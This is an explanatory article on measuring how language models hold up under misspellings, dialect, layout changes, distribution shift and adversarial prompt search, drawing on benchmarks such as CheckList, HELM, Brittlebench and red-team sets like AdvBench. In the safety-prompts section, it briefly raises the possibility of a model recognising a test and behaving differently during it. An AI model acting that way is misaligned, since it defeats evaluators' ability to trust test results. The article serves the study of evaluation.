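# Evaluating the robustness of language models across diverse inputs

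## What a robustness evaluation measures

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Its robustness is the degree to which it keeps answering correctly and behaving as its developers intend when the input differs in wording, language, length or subject from the inputs they trained and tested it on. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) contain only one wording of each question, so a benchmark score estimates how often the model is right on one kind of clean text. Users misspell words, write in dialect, paste in whole documents and ask about things no test-writer thought of. A robustness evaluation measures how much of its benchmark score the model keeps on inputs like these.

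### One question asked five ways

Any current model can answer this question: "A shop sells pencils at 3 for £2. How much do 12 pencils cost?" The answer is £8. An evaluator could ask it unchanged, with misspellings ("A shop sels pencils at 3 for £2. How mcuh do 12 pencls cost?"), or in Glasgow dialect ("Shop's sellin pencils 3 fur £2. Whit's 12 gonnae cost us?"). A fourth version could put a page of unrelated text, such as the minutes of a residents' meeting, before the question. A fifth could change the price to 4 for £2, which makes the answer £6.

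A robust model answers £8 to the first four and £6 to the fifth. The spelling mistakes, the dialect and the minutes do not change its answers. If the minutes mention another price for pencils, the test is flawed because the right answer is no longer clear.

The original wording is the seed question, and each altered version is a variant. Misspelling, dialect and unrelated text are meaning-preserving changes because they leave the correct answer the same. A flip is a change from a correct to an incorrect answer, or the reverse, between two variants of one question. It depends on whether each answer is correct, not on whether the answers differ. If a change in price moves the correct answer from £8 to £6, a model that answers £8 and then £6 has not flipped, but a model that answers £8 both times has.

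An evaluation needs some changes that should leave the answer the same and some that should alter it. A program that always printed "£8" would pass every misspelling test for this question and fail only when the price changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls the two kinds of test invariance tests and directional expectation tests. Invariance tests are easier to run because an evaluator can use text with no answer key and check whether the output changed. Changes that alter the answer usually take more work because somebody has to work out the new answer, which is easy for pencils and hard for a question about a contract.

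### Which inputs count

Whether a Glasgow variant matters depends on who will use the model. The input distribution is the range of inputs a model receives in some setting and how often each kind occurs. A homework helper in Glasgow and an insurance tool in Ohio have different input distributions. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it later receives.

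*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or groups of users. The overall distribution is $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of data from domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share. In subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same but their shares change. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right in standard English and 60% in dialect. It scores 91.5% on a test set where one question in ten is in dialect, but the same model scores 77.5% in a service where half the questions are. In the other case, domain generalization, the model is tested on domains that were missing from its training data, such as patients from a new hospital.

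It is often impossible to tell whether test inputs differ from a language model's training data, because developers rarely publish that data. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), which compared 30 models, left distribution shift out of its robustness scores partly for this reason. An evaluator can still compare the test set with the inputs expected in use, which is the right comparison for most practical purposes.

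### Natural variation and attacks

Natural variation is what people produce without trying to make the model fail, such as typing errors, odd phrasing, writing in a second language, or too much pasted text. An attacker crafts an adversarial input to make the model fail. A typo can be either, depending on how someone chose it, so the text alone is not enough to classify it.

An attack is a search. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write it as

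$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big)$$

where $P$ is the instruction given to the model $f$, $x$ a test item with correct answer $y$, $L$ a measure of error, and $C$ the set of alterations $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The attacker tries alterations, watches the errors and keeps whatever does most damage. A test of natural variation draws alterations roughly as often as users produce them. It yields an estimate of how often users will meet a failure. The search yields something else, the knowledge that a damaging input exists within reach. A model can do badly under attack and still almost never fail an ordinary user, and good results on ordinary typos say little about security.

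The literature often blurs the line between ordinary user mistakes and deliberate attacks. Zhu and colleagues call both "adversarial prompts", which they admit is "a slight abuse of terminology", and present their search algorithms as a way to imitate user mistakes. Some of the resulting prompts do look like user mistakes, but others append "and true is true" five times to the instruction, which no user does. Readers have to find out whether a search picked the inputs before they treat a robustness figure from this work as a forecast for real users.

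### Six ways to score the same answers

Suppose an evaluator puts five seed questions to a model, each in three versions, and gets these results.

| Question | Clean | Misspelt | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right |

Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 10 of 15, or 67%. Worst-variant accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any one kind of variant, here 40% on the misspelt one. Any-correct accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on at least one variant, here 100%. All-correct accuracy is the share it answers correctly on every variant, here 20%, because only question 1 qualifies.

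Questions 2 and 5 flipped in opposite directions between the clean and dialect columns, so both columns show 80%. A report that gave only those two figures would wrongly suggest that dialect makes no difference. The any-correct and all-correct figures also tend to move apart as the evaluator adds variants, even if the model does not change, so an all-correct score over three variants is not comparable with one over ten.

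*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) scores robustness by taking the model's worst result across the altered versions of each item, then averaging over items. For right-or-wrong questions, this equals all-correct accuracy, the share of items the model answers correctly in every version. "Worst case" can therefore mean either the model's lowest accuracy on any one type of alteration or the average of its worst results on each item, and the second measure is much harsher.

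Two further scores deal with repeated attempts at the same task. They exist because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the usual way to estimate it from a larger number of runs. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced. If c of n runs succeed, the estimates are

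$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model completes a task in 6 of 10 runs, its pass@3 is 97% and its pass^3 is 17%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on three candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^3 suits an airline that uses the model to change bookings, because each passenger gets one attempt and the airline needs every attempt to succeed.

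The gap is also wide in current systems. *E-Bench* (July 2026), a benchmark of agents that change records in software products over many steps, reports that the model Kimi-K3 scored 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3. GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% and 57.6%. Kimi-K3 therefore succeeded in some but not all of its three attempts on more than a quarter of the tasks.

When a model's answer flips from right on the clean wording to wrong on the misspelt one, the cause may be the spelling or chance variation between runs. One run per variant cannot distinguish the two, so the test design should specify the number of runs. In *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer and, by design, phrases the same request differently each time, so pass^k reflects some natural variation in wording as well as the agent's own randomness.

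### Robustness testing before 2025

Most of these ideas are older than the chat assistants they now apply to. CheckList, the method in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a program's behaviour without examining its internals. Its users fill in a grid whose rows are linguistic abilities (negation, names, order of events, tolerance of typos) and whose columns are types of test. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on three commercial services that label text as positive or negative. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the label in roughly 6 to 10% of cases. Swapping one place name for another, which should be irrelevant to whether a tweet is a complaint, changed it in 7 to 21%. All three services failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Ordinary accuracy figures had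 not revealed these weaknesses.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, studied changes that should alter the answer. They asked experts to make small edits to test items, usually so that the correct label changed. For example, changing "two similarly-colored chow dogs" to "two similarly-colored cats" makes a true picture caption false. Across ten datasets, performance fell by up to 25%. They also scored whether a model got every item in a cluster right, an early form of all-correct accuracy. They point out that contrast sets are almost the reverse of an attack, since an attacker tries to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. They also note that a contrast set can show that a model has not learned a distinction, but cannot show that it has, because no set covers every nearby input.

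WILDS is a general machine learning benchmark, and most of its ten datasets contain images or molecules. It collects real shifts between hospitals, countries and groups of users, and for several of them it scores models by their performance on the worst group. On satellite photographs, one model reached 55% accuracy for the Americas and 33% for Africa. Koh and colleagues also warn that robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones, a warning that still applies to tests that use typos generated by script. They cite image models that coped with added noise but failed on pictures from a different dataset.

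*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) brought attackers' methods into the field's standard tests. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE, then a leading benchmark of language understanding. The average score of one strong model, ELECTRA, fell from 93.2 to 41.7. The paper's more lasting finding is that about 90% of the items produced by automatic attacks either changed the meaning of the sentence or misled human readers too, so a model marked wrong may have been right. Wang and colleagues removed these items by hand. They also kept only the automatically generated items that fooled all of their trial models, so the 41.7 is a score on items selected for difficulty and does not estimate everyday error.

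*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) included robustness as a standard measure in a large comparison of models, alongside accuracy and fairness. It deliberately made only mild changes to the inputs, such as common misspellings and different capitalization. More accurate models were mostly more robust, with some exceptions. TNLG v2, one of the most accurate models, dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories when the inputs were altered. HELM measured this kind of robustness only for classification, question answering and document search. It did not test long written answers because it was unclear how the correct output should change.

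PromptRobust alters the instruction rather than the question below it, on the reasoning that one bad instruction can spoil every item that follows. It holds 4,788 altered instructions across 13 datasets. Replacing words with near-synonyms lowered models' performance by about a third on average. The average loss was 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure understates the model's vulnerability because a direct search was too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues reused instructions that they had found by attacking ChatGPT. Later papers often call this benchmark PromptBench, which is also the name of a software library for running evaluations that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues released in December 2023.

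### How the 2025 surveys divide the field

Two surveys from 2025 classify this work differently. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into adversarial robustness, robustness to inputs outside the training distribution, and evaluation. It puts spelling errors, multilingual prompts and very long inputs under "adversarial", alongside deliberate attacks. Its formal definition adds the error on the original inputs, the error on the altered ones and the distance between the two, then takes the maximum over all permitted alterations. The definition therefore treats every form of robustness as a worst-case matter and ignores how often an input occurs. The scheme is harmless for classifying papers but close to useless for deciding what to test before releasing a product.

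Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list seven dimensions: resistance to attack, unfamiliar data, sensitivity to the phrasing of prompts, noisy input, consistency, fairness under stress, and demands particular to a task such as coding. Natural noise is a separate dimension, although typos also appear in the attack category. Their table of metrics includes a consistency rate, the share of answer pairs that agree when a model answers the same question across different prompts or runs. This rate needs careful interpretation because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

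Kumar and Mishra find no agreed definition of robustness and no common set of measures. They count generated text among the hardest things to evaluate, and HELM had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier. They also leave to future research how models behave when several kinds of variation occur together. For example, a Glasgow pupil might paste in a page of notes and then type a misspelt question in dialect, combining three kinds of variation in one message.

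## Finding the inputs that existing test sets leave out

Few test sets contain a message like the Glasgow pupil's. Evaluators find such gaps by comparing the test set with the messages people are likely to send. They aim for good coverage, which means that the evaluation represents a large share of the inputs expected in use. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate that share. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a shared document of research ideas, includes the question of whether coverage can be given a figure such as "90%" at all. It also sensibly notes that full coverage is probably unnecessary, since an evaluation only has to cover the situations that matter for its purpose.

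### Starting from the claim

An audit of coverage starts with the claim that the evaluation must support. Suppose a company wants to tell hospitals that its health assistant answers 90% of patients' questions correctly. Its evidence is a score of 90% on 1,000 questions adapted from nursing exams, all in clean English. Because the claim is about patients' questions, the company needs to know what patients ask and how they write. To claim that the assistant works as well in Spanish as in English, it would need many Spanish questions, even if few patients wrote in Spanish.

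*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends a similar first step. It advises test-builders to define what they are measuring, state which parts of it they leave out, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task.

The evaluator then describes the expected inputs, ideally using logs from a pilot. If there are no logs, interviews with likely users or questions patients already send to a hospital helpline are enough for a first attempt. The evaluator sorts a random sample of these inputs by aspect, then sorts the test questions the same way. For the invented health assistant, the comparison might look like this.

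| Aspect | What pilot users sent | What the exam questions contain |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Patients, relatives, carers | Professional exam writers |
| Language | 85% English, 15% Spanish | English |
| Wording | Misspelt or second-language English in 25% of messages | Edited prose |
| Context | Some pasted test results and leaflets | Nothing beyond the question |
| Length | Four words to two pages | One to three sentences |
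| Subject | Side effects, symptoms, appointments | Anatomy, diagnosis, doses |
| Number of turns | Often three or more | One |
| Input type | Typing, dictation, photographs of labels | Typing |

Each combination of values, such as a dictated Spanish question about side effects in the third turn of a conversation, is a cell in a grid. With eight aspects and only three values for each, the grid has 6,561 cells, which is too many for a practical test set to cover. The evaluator therefore has to rank the cells by how often they occur and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A rare question about an overdose may deserve more test items than a common one about opening hours. It also helps to record the number of test items in each cell instead of a tick, because a tick can hide that a cell has only two questions, which are too few to measure much.

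### How the shares change the score

Having seen the table, the company writes two more sets of questions. The assistant scores 82% on misspelt or second-language English and 75% on Spanish, against 90% on clean English. In the pilot these groups made up 25%, 15% and 60% of messages. Expected accuracy is the average of the group scores $a_g$, weighted by each group's share of use $w_g$:

$$A = \sum_g w_g a_g = 0.60 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 82 + 0.15 \times 75 = 85.75\%.$$

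The company should therefore expect 1,425 wrong answers in every 10,000, rather than the 1,000 predicted from its exam score. Spanish speakers send 15% of the messages but receive 26% of the wrong answers.

The shares are also estimates, and a pilot at one hospital may not be representative of another. In the following table, the model stays the same and only its users change.

| Clean English | Misspelt or second-language English | Spanish | Expected accuracy |
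|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 88.05% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 85.75% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 84.25% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 81.60% |

Moving ten percentage points of use from clean English to Spanish lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points. A ten-point error in the shares is therefore tolerable for many purposes, and the average stays between 75% and 90% for any mixture of these three groups. The claim of 90% is wrong for any mixture that includes the two weaker groups.

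Untested inputs are a bigger problem. Suppose that 10% of messages are dictated, that the company has never tested dictation, and that the 85.75% accuracy applies to the rest. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 77.2%, if the assistant gets every dictated question wrong, to 87.2%, if it gets them all right. So "90% coverage" can mean that, if the tested cells are measured well, the untested 10% leaves the overall score uncertain by up to ten points.

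### Where the shares come from

Developers who have no users yet often take test inputs from public chat logs. One of the most useful is WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI collected by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. The users are anonymous, so their demographic make-up is unknown, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) conclude that WildChat over-represents skilled, heavy users. Their paper, *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared the larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In the last ten days of each sample, both ending around September 2024, generating text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% in Copilot. Simple factual lookups made up 16.6% of tasks in WildChat and 49.2% in Copilot. Copilot is hardly a neutral standard, though, because it was part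 of a search engine, which people use to look things up.

Much of WildChat-4.8M is not ordinary conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a filter for frequently repeated text that cut one set of English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), more than 200,000 transcripts probably came from someone running an automated agent through the free service. These are real uses and may belong in a test for a product that programmers will call from their own software, but they would crowd out conversations with people in a test for a health assistant.

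The other large public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a different bias. It comes from a site where visitors try out and compare models, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes its conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and poorly defined tasks.

Donated histories avoid some of these problems. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their own ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and share them. They recruited only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their sample also leaves out occasional users. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat-4.8M overall and 2.6 among WildChat users who met the same conditions. Karnam and colleagues suspect that people behave differently when they know in advance that others will read their chats,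 as WildChat's users did.

Shares also depend on how researchers sort the messages. Health was the most common topic in the donated histories, at 10.1%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. Both results can be true, because a question about a rash could count as health in one scheme and practical guidance in the other. An evaluator therefore cannot use shares from one scheme in a grid built on the other.

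Logs also go out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 using MAUVE, a measure that approaches 1 when two collections of text are alike and 0 when they differ. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54, and later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. Prompts from different places scored only 0.05. Language may explain some of the difference between places, since one of the Paris examples is in French although the study meant to keep only English. Seegmiller and Preum also report large losses in performance, but for small models that they trained on the older or unrepresentative prompts, so this is weak evidence of how a current commercial assistant would perform.

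### What existing test sets contain

Bean and colleagues' review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so it describes academic benchmarks better than it describes the newest tests from AI companies. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other ready-made sources. Convenience sampling was the only sampling method for 12.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

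Questions borrowed from other sources were written for a different purpose, so they may leave out inputs that a robustness test needs. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME does not predict accuracy on problems with awkward numbers. Exam writers also have little reason to repeat a question in several wordings, which a robustness test must do. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) argues that prominent benchmarks also differ from real use in style, because they read like standardised tests or technical documentation, while users are often informal and vague.

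Test sets also favour multiple choice. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reports that it accounts for 32% of HELM's tasks, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The paper estimates that only about 7% of queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something, the skill that multiple choice tests. Those test suites date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones include more long tasks for agents, but the mismatch still matters where developers rely on the older scores.

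Test sets are also skewed in subject and purpose. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) derives six common uses from surveys and usage logs, including summarising, reviewing work and organising data, and finds existing benchmarks for only four. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) carried out a more detailed audit in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*. They gathered about 6,000 questions on climate change that people had asked chatbots, and about 3,100 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. A language model then labelled every question by topic, what the asker wanted and the form of answer expected.

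The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users, who asked much more about policy and the energy transition. Fact lookups made up 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark mostly called for a short answer or a choice from a list, while users expected paragraphs and itemised lists. Liu and colleagues found that these last two gaps persisted among questions on atmospheric science alone, so the mix of topics had not produced them. Adding policy questions to ClimaQA would therefore not have fixed the form of its answers, and an evaluator can run the same check on any grid. The study is weaker evidence about benchmarks in general, because both of its benchmark datasets are parts of ClimaQA, which aims at graduate-level science and was never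 a sample of public questions.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) excludes English-only benchmarks, yet English is still the most frequent language in its collection. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset separately, they found that 56% of entries were translations from English, while 36% were written in the language itself. The ten languages with the most digital resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 with the fewest typically had tests for one to three, often translation or sentiment, and almost none for safety. A language can therefore be listed as covered when few of its uses have been tested. The health company could translate its nursing exam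 into Spanish and still have no example of what a Spanish-speaking patient asks.

For multi-turn conversations, the evidence consists more of examples than of counts. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, compares itself with earlier tests of open-ended answers. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts from real users, all single-turn. MT-Bench is multi-turn, but experts wrote its 80 prompts. MultiChallenge is also multi-turn, but its makers synthesised the conversations from invented personas and then edited them by hand. None of these three tests combines real users with multi-turn conversations.

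The largest gap in existing test sets is combinations of different kinds of prompt change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which harmless changes to the prompt lowered models' scores and changed their ranking. Its paper tabulates 11 earlier works by the kinds of change they include. Seven alter the instructions, five alter the prompt at a broader level, such as the order of answer options, four alter individual words, two use paraphrases, and one makes changes specific to a task. Five of the 11 cover only one kind, and none covers more than three. None includes both paraphrases and the broader changes to the prompt.

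Brittlebench covers all five kinds of change. A tick in this table means that a study tested that kind of change somewhere, but the study may not have combined it with another in one message. The table also has no column for language, number of turns or pasted text, so it leaves out most of what makes the Glasgow pupil's message difficult.

### Safety prompts and real queries

Tests of harmful behaviour usually consist of requests that a model ought to refuse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known sets of these, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words that prompts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The benchmark prompts' similarity to each other was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries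 was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

Part of this gap would appear with any test set on a single theme, because requests for harmful things resemble one another more than they resemble a mixture of homework, code and recipes. Kaur adds the more important caveat that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use rather than attacks. The comparison shows that these benchmarks do not represent everyday queries, but they could still be close to what real attackers send, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The LMSYS queries are also an imperfect sample of everyday use, because many came from people testing models.

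If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts, and those prompts count as independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful output is below 0.57% on prompts drawn the same way. The result sets no limit on the rate for other prompts. A model could pass the test and still fail on a type of request that is very common in use but almost absent from the test. To apply the result to actual use, the evaluator needs evidence of how the test prompts relate to the prompts users send. Kaur proposes that every report state the distance between its prompts and each part of the expected traffic. Even with that evidence, the result would not apply if the model recognised the test and behaved differently during it.

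### When every cell is full

A test set can match real use on every aspect in the grid and still differ in other ways. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. The classifiers were right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Suh and Chang then selected conversations from pairs of collections so that both had the same mix of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up, numbers of turns and lengths. This lowered the classifiers' accuracy at telling the two collections apart by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most of what distinguished the collections was therefore not covered by the categories that people use to describe conversations.

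An evaluator can check this with little effort by training a classifier to tell test questions from logged messages, then reading the ones it classifies most confidently. In one comparison of three collections, a classifier trained on 400 conversations from each reached 65% accuracy, about twice the rate of guessing. Accurate classification does not prove that the test score is wrong, since the classifier may rely on a difference that doesn't affect any model's performance. But when Suh and Chang tested assistants on simulated users, the assistants' scores and the gaps between them varied substantially with the collection used to train the simulated users.

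## Testing changes in spelling, layout and wording

Superficial differences between test questions and real messages are the easiest to reproduce. A short script can misspell words or reorder answer options, and a language model can write paraphrases. These changes don't alter the question's meaning, so the evaluator can reuse the original answer key. The table shows the main kinds of change, applied to the earlier question about pencils.

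| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or swapped letters | How mucj do 12 pencisl cost? |
| Split or merged words | Howmuch do 12 pen cils cost? |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the question |
| Layout | Options labelled I, II and III instead of A, B and C |
| Option order | £8 listed first instead of third |
| Added persona or phrase | You are a maths teacher. This is very important to me. |
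| Paraphrase | If three pencils cost £2, what would a dozen come to? |

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests even smaller edits, using 677 pairs of maths problems that differ only in the characters' names or in details such as writing "$5" instead of "5 dollars".

In tests from 2025 and 2026, typing errors usually lowered scores more than paraphrases did. Paraphrases still changed many individual answers, even where the average score hardly moved.

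### Layout and option order

The best-known result on layout, now dated, comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only details such as capitals, spacing and the marks between parts of a prompt. It defined spread as the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst layouts. LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, had a spread of up to 76 points, but the median spread across 53 tasks and several models, with ten layouts each, was 7.5 points.

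Spreads and all-correct scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of variants. Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so using one good layout for every model does not make a comparison fair.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varies prompts using 6 styles of option label, 7 separators, 6 option orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and the presence or absence of worked examples. These combine to give 6,552 variants of each question. The collection holds 250 million predictions, all from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about large commercial systems.

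One of these models, OLMo, scored from 1% to 99% on different variants of HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The order of the answer options may explain much of that range. Some variants put the correct answer first in every question, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% on them. An evaluator who reorders options should vary the position of the correct answer from question to question.

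The other changes had smaller effects. Rephrasing the instruction changed the accuracy of another model, Mistral, by 8 points when averaged over everything else. Adding worked examples before the question narrowed the range of scores, but ranges of more than 20 points remained common.

### Losses by kind of change

Brittlebench, the October 2026 benchmark of harmless prompt changes, compares different kinds of change on larger models. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested two commercial models from 2025 and six open ones, after checks on samples of the riskiest changes showed almost no loss of meaning.

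The table gives each model's clean accuracy, averaged over the six tests without worked examples, and the percentage points it lost.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
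| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Each loss is for the worst variant in its group. Claude's 6.49-point loss comes from runs of extra spaces scattered through the text. It lost 4.28 points on typos and 0.19 on spaces around punctuation. Averaged over the six word-level edits, Claude lost 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. The word-level group also has six edits and the other groups have three each, so it has more chances to include one that causes a large loss.

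The six tests differ so much that the averages are imprecise. The 95% interval for the word-level loss runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The data are therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-5 loses more from misspelling than Claude does.

GPT-5's losses are also oddly uniform. It lost at least 3.5 points on all 12 changes outside the padding group, including spaces around punctuation, yet gained 0.8 points with five spaces of padding at each end. Something other than the edits may have lowered all 12 scores, but Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so we cannot tell from their results.

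Paraphrasing did little harm to the other seven models' scores, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. Users' own rewordings could be harder for the models.

The models differed most in how padding affected them. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered Claude's by 1.87 points. For Qwen3 8B, the loss grew from 16.5 to 27.3 points when the prompt included worked examples. Habba and colleagues found that worked examples make models steadier, but they tested different kinds of change, and the Qwen3 8B result shows that their finding does not always hold for padding.

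Added text also affected models unevenly. Adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 14.8 points and Claude's by 1.0. An older paper, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), reports that even adding a greeting or a closing "Thank you" changed many predictions. This includes every changed prediction, whether or not it became less accurate.

Romanou and colleagues also ran Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on two tests in which the model writes its own answer. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level edits cut Qwen's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then could not run. However, the edits included splitting about 30% of the words, and few programmers would paste in code like that.

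On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, padding cut Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama lost only 4.5 points. Added text raised Llama's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. A gain that large suggests Llama's score on the clean prompt was below what it could do.

### How many errors, and where

By default, Brittlebench's script gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. Most people make far fewer typos than that, so an evaluator should test several rates, including low ones. Romanou and colleagues did this for two large open models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, while extra spaces and blank lines had small, irregular effects no matter how many were added.

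*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) changed one letter in each affected word and varied the share of words affected. It compared this with adding fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text without damaging any word. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on GSM8K.

| Share of words affected | Wrong key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
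|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 46.1% | 33.8% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 84.0% |

Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling can break it into fragments that the model has rarely seen. Fillers add familiar tokens and leave the other tokens unchanged. The number of fragments does not fully explain the damage. Errors typical of scanned text broke up more words than swapped letters did, but they lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on GSM8K by only 4 points, compared with 16 for swapped letters. That comparison used 100 questions per test.

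The effect of an error also depends on its position. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in the part needed for the answer. The errors lowered scores by 2.5 points in the irrelevant sentence and by 21.0 points in the relevant part.

Of the GSM8K problems that a model had solved in their clean form, it failed 77% when the swapped characters fell within a number and 33% when they did not. Part of this difference comes from a flaw in the test. Turning 48 into 84 can change the correct answer, but responses are still marked against the old one. The drops in maths accuracy in this study therefore overstate the effect of misspelling. Romanou and colleagues avoided this flaw by keeping typos out of mathematical expressions.

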